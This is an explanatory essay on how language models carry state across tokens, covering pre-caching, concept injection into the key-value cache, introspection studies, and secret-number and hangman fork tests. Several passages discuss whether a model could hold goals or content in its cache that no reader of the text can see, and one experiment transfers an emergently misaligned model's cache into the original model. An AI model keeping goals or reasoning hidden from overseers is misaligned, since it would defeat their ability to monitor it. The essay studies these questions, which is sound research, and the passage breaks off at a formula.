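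Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how models solve this kind of task. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of small language models, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They predicted what they would see inside a model that updated the state step by step, and inside one that combined the updates in groups.

In one test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the model gave a different final answer. They then restored the original vectors at the first few positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model combines updates in groups, the first rearrangement's effect moves further along the sequence in deeper layers, so the number of positions they have to restore should grow exponentially with depth. It did. Simple classifiers trained to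 read the current state from the vectors also succeeded on exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

Some models first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers however long the sequence is, and then combined groups to find the rest of the answer. These models usually did worse on long sequences than the others. In general, models were perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary prose.

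Another line of work looks at cases where the state is uncertain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with hidden states. An observer who knew how the process worked could keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Every new token $x$ updates the belief state by multiplying it by a matrix $T^{(x)}$ and rescaling, so after $n$ tokens it is

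$$
\eta_n\propto\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)}T^{(x_2)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}
$$

For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used a linear fit to recover almost the same fractal from the final residual stream. The fit failed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so the pattern was not an artefact of the method.

This updating need not be done step by step, because a product of matrices can be grouped in any way, just like a series of swaps. Shai and colleagues did not test how the models arrive at their belief states, but *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that attention carries out the updates in parallel, with different heads adding up different parts of the influence of earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues' processes were far simpler than natural language,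 with at most five hidden states and three kinds of token, so the results may not carry over.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks by how a program changes its variables. In the easiest kind, the program sets a variable only once, as in "let x = 4", and in the next it can set the variable again. In the third, it computes a new value from the old one, as in "x = x + 5", and in the hardest it copies or swaps values between variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier kinds. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy fell as the sequences got longer and came close to zero on the hardest problems.

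Either a depth limit or small errors that build up over a long sequence would produce a decline like this, so the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Transformers trained directly on the benchmark's tasks did not learn the hardest kind even at the lengths they were trained on, which is difficult to reconcile with Merrill and Sabharwal's success on a similar task. Learning these shortcuts seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

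### Writing a result down

If the model writes "the ball is now in the middle", the embedding of "middle" is the input to layer 1 at the next position. Layer 1 can read the word there and at every later position, however many layers the model needed to work it out. The model can then use all its layers to work out the next swap. Even a four-layer model could follow any number of swaps this way, as long as it wrote down the ball's position correctly after each one and the text fitted into the context window.

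Writing tokens is slower than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, again assuming the standard conjectures, that a transformer of fixed depth gains nothing on the hardest tracking tasks if the number of written tokens grows only as fast as $\log n$. Each written token also requires a full forward pass and takes up a place in the context window.

Mozer and colleagues accept that writing gets around the depth limit, but they call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing, such as deciding what kind of bank Fred drove to. They compare it to constantly having to remind oneself how two characters in a novel are related. This is a fair complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't show that a transformer with room to write cannot keep track of a changing situation. Mozer and colleagues would prefer to feed results from deep layers back to shallow ones without turning them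 into text, which requires a different architecture.

Writing also loses detail, because a token holds far less information than the vector that produced it. It doesn't include the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "middle" 60% and "left" 40%, and the program draws "middle", layer 1 at later positions reads only "middle". The model could express its uncertainty by writing "probably in the middle", but that takes more tokens.

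An experiment by Shai and colleagues shows how much information can be lost before the next token is drawn. Their process produced two random bits, then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. It had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The final layer did not represent these differences well, but Shai and colleagues could recover them from the vectors of all the layers combined. When two belief states give the same probabilities for the next token, the drawn token can't show which of them the model was in.

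Those differences stay in the cache after the model writes the token, however. The keys and values at the position where it made the prediction can carry them to later positions, but only in the same layer or higher ones. In the cup example, later tokens can therefore read "middle" from layer 1 upwards, but they can read any record of the 40% chance of "left" only in higher layers.

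## What the cached vectors hold besides the words

If the cache held a record of the 40% chance of "left", nobody could find it by reading the words, even though the tokens and weights determine it. To keep a goal in the cache this way, a model would have to store it at one position and use it at later ones.

Researchers studying storage have mainly asked whether training leads a model to compute some information because it will help with later tokens, or to compute only what it needs to predict the next one. To test whether later tokens use the stored information, they change the cache, leave the text alone, and see whether the model's predictions change.

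### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations of why a model's vectors are useful at later positions. The first, pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but helps at later positions. The second, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later positions happen to benefit from the same results.

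Suppose a detective story mentions that the gardener is left-handed. If the model immediately works out that he therefore can't have fired the shot, it is pre-caching, because the inference does little to predict the next word but may help a great deal three chapters later. Recognising that "gardener" refers to a person is a breadcrumb, because it helps with the next word straight away and again later, when the model has to choose between "he" and "it".

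It may seem odd that training would ever produce pre-caching, since it scores each prediction only on the token that comes next. But the vectors at one position feed into the predictions at later positions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce all the errors in a passage together. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the error of the prediction at position $j$. The adjustment depends on the sum

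$$
\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j
$$

in which each term measures how the error at $j$ responds to the computation at $i$. The terms with $j=i$ reward computations that help at once. The terms with $j>i$ reward computations that help later, and these are the ones that can lead to pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms with $j>i$, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training doesn't adjust what an earlier position computes to make it more useful to later ones. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model does, then breadcrumbs, the features that earlier positions compute for their own predictions, are enough for later predictions too.

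They first checked that training can produce pre-caching at all, with a task designed to reward it. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch, which is on with probability $p$. When the switch is off, the model should output $x_n$. When it is on, the right output is

$$
\sin(10x_{n-1})+\sin(10x_{n-2})+\cdots+\sin(10x_{n-10})
$$

The answer at each position never includes the sine of the number at that position. But a two-layer model that computes each sine as the number arrives only has to add up ten stored results later, while one that waits must compute all ten sines in a single layer.

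Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. A linear fit also recovered each sine from the ordinary models' first-layer output at the position where the number arrived. With $p$ at 0.01, the ordinary model still learned to compute the sines, though about nine in ten of them are never needed.

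On ordinary text, the benefit was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss (a measure of prediction error) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So the myopic model kept about 94% of the improvement from reading earlier positions, even though its training never rewarded those positions for helping later ones.

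Wu and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the next token, giving it the ordinary model's vectors for all earlier positions. This network didn't have to compute anything for later tokens, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model seems to lose very little accuracy on the next token by helping to predict later ones.

These results come from a small model from 2019. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn pre-caching. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, as before. Still, the trend suggests that larger models prepare for later tokens more than the GPT-2 result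 indicates.

### What else produces useful leftovers

Even a very small model can evidently depend heavily on pre-caching, so size is not the only factor. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues did for GPT-2. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Both the texts and the models differ between the two studies, so it isn't clear why the gap is larger.

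Myopic training can hurt partly because some methods need two layers to work together. In another of Rofin and colleagues' tasks, the model reads a random sequence and must then name the tokens that most often followed "A". A good method is for layer 1 to mark every position just after an "A" and for layer 2 to collect the tokens at those positions. The marks don't help predict the next token within the random sequence, so myopic training doesn't train layer 1 to make them, and the myopic models never learned the task.

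In the story models, pre-caching had little to do with grammar, since Rofin and colleagues could read a word's part of speech from the vectors about equally well with either kind of training. But pre-caching did help the ordinary models represent how far into the story a token was, which is closer to what a writer with a plan would need to track.

Rofin and colleagues describe a third source of content that is useless at the position where it appears, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer has the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions may also run at others where it doesn't help.

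Rofin and colleagues studied a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represented these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. When the researchers traced this back through training, they found that the reward for predicting the next move had no detectable effect on how the model represented these squares. Pre-caching had a small effect, and circuit sharing seemed to have a larger one.

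This makes the GPT-2 result harder to interpret. Myopic training removes the reward for pre-caching but doesn't prevent circuit sharing. Some of the information that the myopic GPT-2 used from earlier positions may therefore have been useless at those positions, even though the breadcrumbs hypothesis explains it as a product of next-token prediction.

### Does looking ahead mean preparing?

Researchers can often use a model's vectors at the current position to predict, better than chance, which tokens it will write several positions later. This might mean that the model has prepared those tokens in advance. Rofin and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters.

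They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into a sum of many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. Wherever a feature was active, they set it to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For a feature at position $i$, they calculated

$$
Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}
$$

where $d_{i+1}$ is the change in the prediction for the next token and each $d_j$ is the change in the prediction for a later token $j$. A feature with a high $Q$ matters mostly later, as a pre-cached feature should.

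Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps that use the vector at the current position to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features the maps relied on. If looking ahead depended on pre-caching, the maps should have relied most on features with a high $Q$. Instead, they relied less on these features at every distance tested. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

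It is good evidence about the next few words, but weaker evidence about goals. Suppose a model is writing a program and one of its features records that the current function must return a list. That feature could influence a line fifty tokens later without helping to predict any of the next five. Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most extreme values of $Q$, high or low, were often related to code and the formal structure of text. When they strengthened features with a high $Q$, the model wrote more code and punctuation. So Gemma 2 computes features that matter mainly for later tokens, but these are not the features that best predict its next few words.

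Another limitation, which Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, is that $Q$ describes how a finished model uses a feature, so it can't show whether the model learned that feature because of its later usefulness.

### How far ahead the vectors reach

How far ahead a model computes seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several kinds of sequence. They compressed all the vectors a model computed for a prompt into a short code, and did the same for the final-layer vector at each token the model then wrote. They then measured how much information the prompt's code contained about each later code.

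On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code shared more information with the first token the model wrote than with any later one. Ten tokens later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that.

The other main task was to find a path through a network. The prompt listed the links between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Here the shared information did not steadily decline. On short paths, with two intermediate points, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the destination.

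Shared information alone is weak evidence of planning. The prompt largely determines which paths are correct, so the early and late vectors could share information simply because both depend on the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that their metric does not measure planning directly, and use it only for comparisons within a task.

Their comparison of alternative paths is more convincing. Each network had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When the model wrote one correct path, the vectors it had computed for the prompt also contained information about the other. On short paths, they contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a correct path just 60% of the time. The prompt vectors therefore seem to distinguish correct paths from the decoy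 before the model writes anything.

But these models had been trained specifically to find paths. A general-purpose language model may do less of this, or do it only for some prompts.

### Putting a concept into the cache

None of these results shows that a later token uses cached content which a reader of the text could not find there. In an ordinary run this is hard to test, because the cache cannot change unless the text or the weights change too. Researchers can get round the problem by editing the vectors. After an edit, the cache is

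$$
C(x_1,\dots,x_t)+\delta
$$

where $\delta$ is the total difference the edit makes. If the model's later predictions depend on which edit the researcher chose, that information must have come through the cache, since the text is unchanged.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. Their paper, *Latent Introspection*, is the full paper behind the post by vgel and colleagues, who argued that transformers are stateful within a conversation.

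The vector for a concept such as cats came from comparing the model's internal vectors for "Please talk about cats" with those for "Please talk about anything". Adding this vector while the model wrote freely made it start talking about cats. In the experiment, though, the model wrote nothing while the vector was in place. The program ran a fixed first exchange through the network with the vector added in layers 21 to 42, and stored the keys and values. It then removed the vector and appended a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. After supplying the words "The answer is", it measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

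The model could not have worked out the answer from its own strange behaviour, because the text was the same with or without the injection. The keys and values in the first twenty layers were also the same, since a change in one layer can affect later positions only in higher layers.

The result depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. The table gives the average probability of "yes" over nine concepts. The first two rows come from the paper, and the last two come from the post by vgel and colleagues.

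| Text added to the prompt | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| An explanation of how the cache carries information, with the abstract of an earlier study | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| A poetic text about attention and memory | 46.9% | 30.2% |

The injection had a large effect with the explanatory document, almost no effect without a document, and the opposite effect with the poetic text.

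The 39-point rise isn't a general bias towards "yes" caused by the injection disturbing the model, though some of it may come from the model being less certain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with other questions. For questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans need oxygen, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. For matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it changed by at most 8 points. But for factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts by more than for the question about injected thoughts. Random noise of the same strength as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the answer about injected thoughts.

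The model also did better when the message asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" than when it described the injection correctly. With the vague wording, its accuracy peaked at 84%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the added document was meaningless filler. It also did about as well when the message wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so what it was responding to didn't include how the change had been made.

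### Which concept was it?

A stricter test is whether the later vectors reveal which concept the researchers injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, along with the option of no injection. They measured how much information the model's choice of number gave about the injected concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17, bits of information.

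They recovered 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. (The post by vgel and colleagues describes an earlier version of the study, which reported 1.36.) They took these readings at layer 62 because the information dropped sharply in the last two layers. The readings therefore reflect what the network's vectors contained shortly before the end, and the answer a user would have seen was less accurate.

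Recognition varied widely between concepts. With the explanatory document, the readings identified "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept and "truth" 95.6% of the time, but they almost never identified cats or bread. This was partly due to a bias toward certain answers, since "programming" made up 43% of the guesses averaged over all nine concepts. The figures in bits account for this bias, because a guess that is equally common for every concept carries no information about which one was injected.

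Perhaps the most telling result came from the prompt with no document, where the injection hardly changed the probability of "yes" but the vectors at layer 62 still held 0.61 bits of information about the concept. The cache had carried information forward to the later position even though the model would almost certainly have answered "no" if asked whether it noticed anything.

In tests on larger models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly identified whether an injection was present 88.6% of the time when given the explanatory document. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was right 75.2% of the time without the document but only 37.9% with it, mainly because it then reported an injection in 97% of the cases where there was none. A model's statements about its cached vectors are therefore unreliable evidence of what those vectors contain.

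### A cache from a different model

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried something closer to transferring a goal. They took a version of the same Qwen model in which narrow retraining had led to broad misbehaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. This version processed the first part of the conversation, and the original model then continued from its cache.

The swap raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.8 percentage points on average for questions about injection, but by 11.9 points for the opinion questions. A second version of the test, which used a vector that captured the difference between the two models, raised it by 2.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

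Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call these results exploratory and don't interpret them as detection. The results are interesting as evidence about the cache because vectors computed by another set of weights changed the original model's answers, while the model gave little sign of detecting them. This is far from enough to show that the misaligned model's aims transferred with its cache, because a change in answers about pizza or social media isn't a change in aims.

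### A word put in the model's mouth

The injections above test whether a model can answer questions about its stored vectors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes a related experiment on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, in which the vectors influence how a model explains something it has apparently just said.

Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though Claude had said it. When Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Claude normally said it was an accident.

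Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added at positions before the word. This time Claude often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. The text was the same in both cases, so the change must have come through the stored vectors.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and had another model judge whether each reply treated the word as an accident. Adding the vector after the word, in the question about whether it was intended, did not have a similar effect. This rules out the simplest explanation, that any extra bread-related activity makes the model more willing to accept the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and peaked when the vector was added at a layer slightly more than halfway through the model.

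To judge whether it meant to say a word, a model could read a stored prediction from just before the word, or it could look at the earlier text again and work out what it would have said. In an ordinary run, both methods give the same answer. Lindsey's result shows that the model doesn't work only from the raw words, but the result doesn't fully settle which method the model uses, because a vector for "bread" also changes what the model finds when it looks back at the sentence. The sentence may then seem to have been about bread, which would make "bread" a natural reply.

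In another test, Lindsey added a vector for an unrelated word at the positions of a sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance. The same positions could therefore supply either the original words or the injected word, depending on what the model was asked. Lindsey warns that the result depends on the details of the prompt, and that it shows the ability exists but not how general it is.

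### Effect without recognition

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object to reading too much into results like these. Adding a vector for "death" makes the model more likely to produce words and ideas related to death. When the model then picks "death" from a list, this may be just another effect of the vector, and the model needn't have recognised that something is present in its own earlier vectors.

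Pearson-Vogel and colleagues shuffled the list, but this is only a partial answer. The model had to produce a number instead of the word "death", so a simple tendency to output the word would not have been enough. But a leftover vector for "death" could still make that item on the list stand out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and also point out that the later vectors revealed most about the concept under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

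Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments used 821 concepts and two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In their main experiments, they kept the vector in place while the model answered, so these experiments don't test the cache alone. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

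When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong answers to at least be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but don't directly detect what it is. When they removed the vector before Qwen began its answer, Qwen named the right concept much less often. This fits their view that a correct name usually comes from the vector's continuing influence.

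They also found that a "yes" can be misleading. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed best at detecting injections, it also said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

This is a strong objection to the claim that models know what is in their cache, but a much weaker one to the claim that cached content affects what they do. A person who has skipped lunch may be short-tempered in a meeting without realising that hunger is the reason. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text contained no information about the concept, but that information was present at a later position, after they had removed the vector. It must have passed through the cache, whether or not the model recognised it.

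Whether recognition matters for goals depends on what maintaining a goal requires. If the goal only has to keep steering the output, a lasting effect is enough. If the model must also be able to report the goal or check its progress against it, it needs something more, which these experiments don't clearly show.

### Injected content and the model's own

The injections show what later positions can do with unusual content once someone has put it in the cache, but not that a model puts similar content there itself. Ordinary text may never produce vectors like the one Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added in 22 layers at once, which was strong enough to change the topic when the model wrote freely.

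Removing something the model computed itself is better evidence about ordinary runs. Rofin and colleagues set features of Gemma 2 to zero at one position and found that predictions at later positions changed. But many of those features recorded things any reader could see, such as that the text was computer code. The experiment therefore shows that later predictions depend on results the model stored earlier, but not that those results include anything hidden from a reader.

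Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros to a fixed length. The padding adds no information about the problem, but it gives the model extra positions at which to compute. The researchers found evidence that ordinary models use these positions for pre-caching, which means computing information that will be useful at later tokens. The cache may therefore hold partial results that never appear in the text, though a reader could still work them out from the two numbers.

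Lindsey also looked for content unrelated to the words being written, this time without adding any vectors. He asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. On the tokens of the copied sentence, the model's vectors moved towards the one for "aquariums", more strongly than when he told it not to think about aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do so. The basic effect appeared in every model he tested.

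So a model can represent one thing while it writes about another, and the keys and values computed from those vectors go into the cache. But "aquariums" was in the prompt, so any later token could attend to it directly. Lindsey measured how strongly the model represented the word, not whether later tokens used that representation. A more demanding test would have the model choose the word itself and keep it out of the text.

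## Can a model hold a choice it has not written down?

A simple test is to ask a model to think of a number and keep it secret. The model has to choose something the prompt doesn't contain, then answer questions about it without having written it down. A number is much less to remember than a plan, but either would have to reach later tokens through the cache.

Playing one game well doesn't show that the model has chosen a number. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes this point about twenty questions, where a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones instead of choosing an object at the start. Each answer rules out some of the remaining objects, and a careful player could play a whole game this way without contradicting itself. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark in which the model picks a secret word, the model loses if it contradicts itself. The simulated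 user sometimes tries to catch a contradiction by guessing words that earlier answers have ruled out. This tests whether the model keeps track of its answers, but not whether it ever chose a word.

The fork test avoids this problem. A program makes several copies of a conversation up to the point where the model says it has a number, then asks a different question in each. The model can't adjust its answer in one copy to fit its answers in the others, because no copy contains the others' text. If it says its number is above five in one copy and below four in another, no single number fits both answers.

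The same text produces the same cache, so any number held in the cache must be the same in every copy and in every new game that opens with the same words.

### Replaying a conversation at temperature zero

Anyone can run a fork test by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token, and running the same conversation twice with a different first question each time. In one replay posted online, a Mistral model wrote that it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. It then gave the number as greater than 50 in one continuation and as 50 or less in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 also failed the test.

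Rounding can make two runs differ even at temperature zero, especially on a commercial server, as critics pointed out. But the person who ran the replay had checked that the Mistral model gave the same output when nothing changed. Critics also objected that developers train models to give probabilities for sampling at a temperature of one, so the models may behave unusually at zero. Repeating each question many times at a temperature of one avoids this problem.

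### Ten questions about one number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, did this with 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it, and supplied the model's reply themselves, a fixed sentence saying that it had thought of one. They then asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 separate trials for each. An honest player who has a number says "yes" to exactly one of the ten, so

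$$
\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{“is it } i\text{?”})=1
$$

even if the number changes from game to game.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. GPT-4.1 said "no" to every number in all 2,000 trials, which an honest player with a number between 1 and 10 could not do. The other six models had sums between about 0.2 and 1.2, including 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

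The sum can show that a model has no secret number but not that it has one, because a model without one can also reach a sum near 1. If such a model says "yes" a tenth of the time to each of the ten numbers, matching the odds of a correct guess, the sum is $10\times0.1=1$. If it always gives the likelier answer instead, it says "no" every time and the sum is 0. Huang and colleagues think most of the models were doing something like this.

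The answers for individual numbers are more informative. Every trial began with identical text, so a model with a number in its cache should have said "yes" almost always to that number and almost never to the others. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, it said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials. This looks more like a settled choice, but a low temperature exaggerates any preference, including one that the model forms only when it reads the question.

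GPT-4o's sums also changed erratically when Huang and colleagues changed the range. With three numbers to choose from, the sum was 2.18, so on average the model said "yes" to more than two of the three. With nine numbers it was about 2.0, and with twenty it was 0.08. The sum for ten numbers, 1.085, seems to be close to 1 only by coincidence.

### Contradictions in longer games

Models can contradict themselves within a single conversation too. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a fast version of Gemini 3 had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70.

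Huang and colleagues measured how long models last before contradicting themselves. They told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to pick an object in secret, then asked up to 250 random questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They played 200 games with each model. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after a mean of 41 questions and never reached the end. GPT-4o lasted a mean of 75 questions and reached the end in 13.5% of games. They argue that a player with a real object in mind only has to compare two things each time, whereas a player without one has to check every answer against a growing list of earlier answers.

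But they also ran a control that counts against this explanation. They told GPT-4o what its object was at every question, so it didn't have to remember it. It still reached the end without contradicting itself in only 21% of games, and the mean number of questions fell slightly, to 68.

Many of these contradictions probably arose because the comparisons were hard to make. Of the 158 games that failed with the object stated, 90 failed on a question about density or hardness, and it isn't obvious whether a bicycle, for example, is denser than plastic. Giving the model correct rankings as well raised the pass rate only to 27.5%. Each ranking covered different objects, so the model may still have had to judge most comparisons for itself.

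Huang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping a hidden object in mind. Judging by their figures, though, most of the failures would probably have happened even if the model had been told its object. The lack of a fixed object may still explain some of them, since failures on questions about length fell from 57 games to 21 once the model was told.

Their last experiment used a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers and, without writing them down, follow a series of steps that duplicated, moved and removed numbers. If the model does every step correctly, the last number left always matches one set aside earlier. Models that answered without reasoning nearly always failed, though the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, succeeded in 26% of games. DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning tokens first, succeeded in all 150.

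Huang and colleagues had scripted DeepSeek-R1's earlier replies, so it presumably made up the four numbers in its reasoning at the end and worked through the whole trick there, rather than holding them from the start. A model could also succeed without following the steps, by naming the same number twice. About two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7.

### Asking for the secret along the way

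A researcher can also copy the game after every turn and ask for the secret in the copy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, while one model answered another's questions about a secret choice from ten candidates. When the candidates were numbers, GPT-4o named a different number than it had the time before on 43% of turns. ByteDance's Seed-1.6 did so on 17%. Both models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't account for the changes. Luo and colleagues describe the results as drift in the model's internal belief about its target.

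Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may never have had a belief that could drift. The question adds new tokens to the text, and the answer shows only what the model favours after processing them.

To test this, Shkolnikov told two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten. In another version, the prompt told the model which option was its secret. The model then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. So the model does answer repeated questions consistently when its choice is in the prompt.

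Shkolnikov also let the model pick an option by ordinary sampling and put the result into the conversation. In about 99% of the copies made after that, the model preferred the option it had picked, so for these models, writing a choice down was nearly always enough to make it last.

Since every run that reached "DONE" had the same text, Shkolnikov concludes that no run could have had a choice of its own. This is correct, but all the runs could still have shared one choice. The spread of answers is the evidence against that. If the cache had held a choice of option 8, the model should have named option 8 nearly every time, as it did when the prompt stated the choice.

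A model can write down its choice and still fail to use it. This happened in another of Mozer and colleagues' examples, though it is only one conversation. A reasoning version of Gemini 3 chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and the model again answered "lower", although Mozer and colleagues say the number was still in its input.

### Hangman and a hidden illness

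*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports fork tests on two games. In Hangman, the model picks a word and a simulated player guesses letters. In the other, the model plays a patient with a secret illness, and a simulated medical trainee asks about symptoms.

After four turns, the program copies the conversation. In one copy, it asks the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular word or illness, either the revealed one or one of four alternatives that also fit everything the model has said. The model passes if it says "yes" to the one it revealed and "no" to the rest. It fails if it gave the secret away before the program made the copies.

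Baldelli and colleagues played 50 games in each condition. The table shows the percentage that the models passed.

| Model and game | Conversation only | All earlier reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, Hangman | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Hangman | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B, Hangman | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B, Hangman | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, illness | 2 | 66 | 70 |
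| GPT-OSS 120B, illness | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, illness | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B, illness | 14 | 82 | 56 |

All four are reasoning models, but in the "conversation only" condition the program discarded their reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do. For the private notes, the program called the model again after each reply to rewrite a short note, then added the note to the next prompt, hidden from the player. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

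The models did worse when they had to decide for themselves when to update the notes. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of Hangman games this way, compared with 92% when the program made it update the notes every turn. Its low scores in the illness game came instead from often revealing the illness during the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation. These mostly did no better than having no memory, because the secret had never appeared in the conversation. One exception, Mem0, raised GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate in the illness game from 26% to 50%.

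The player can't see the notes, but the model reads them as tokens. The improvement therefore shows that writing a secret down helps a model keep it, but not that a model can keep one in the cache alone.

Without notes, a model can change its word partway through a game, as in Baldelli and colleagues' example from the Gemini 3 app. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model chose the word "GALAXY" and displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an "A", the word in the new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and the model answered that there wasn't.

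### An impossibility theorem and its gap

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no chatbot without private memory can play such games properly. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the conversation before turn $t$, and $x_t$ the player's new message. The chatbot draws its reply from probabilities that depend on these alone:

$$
y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)
$$

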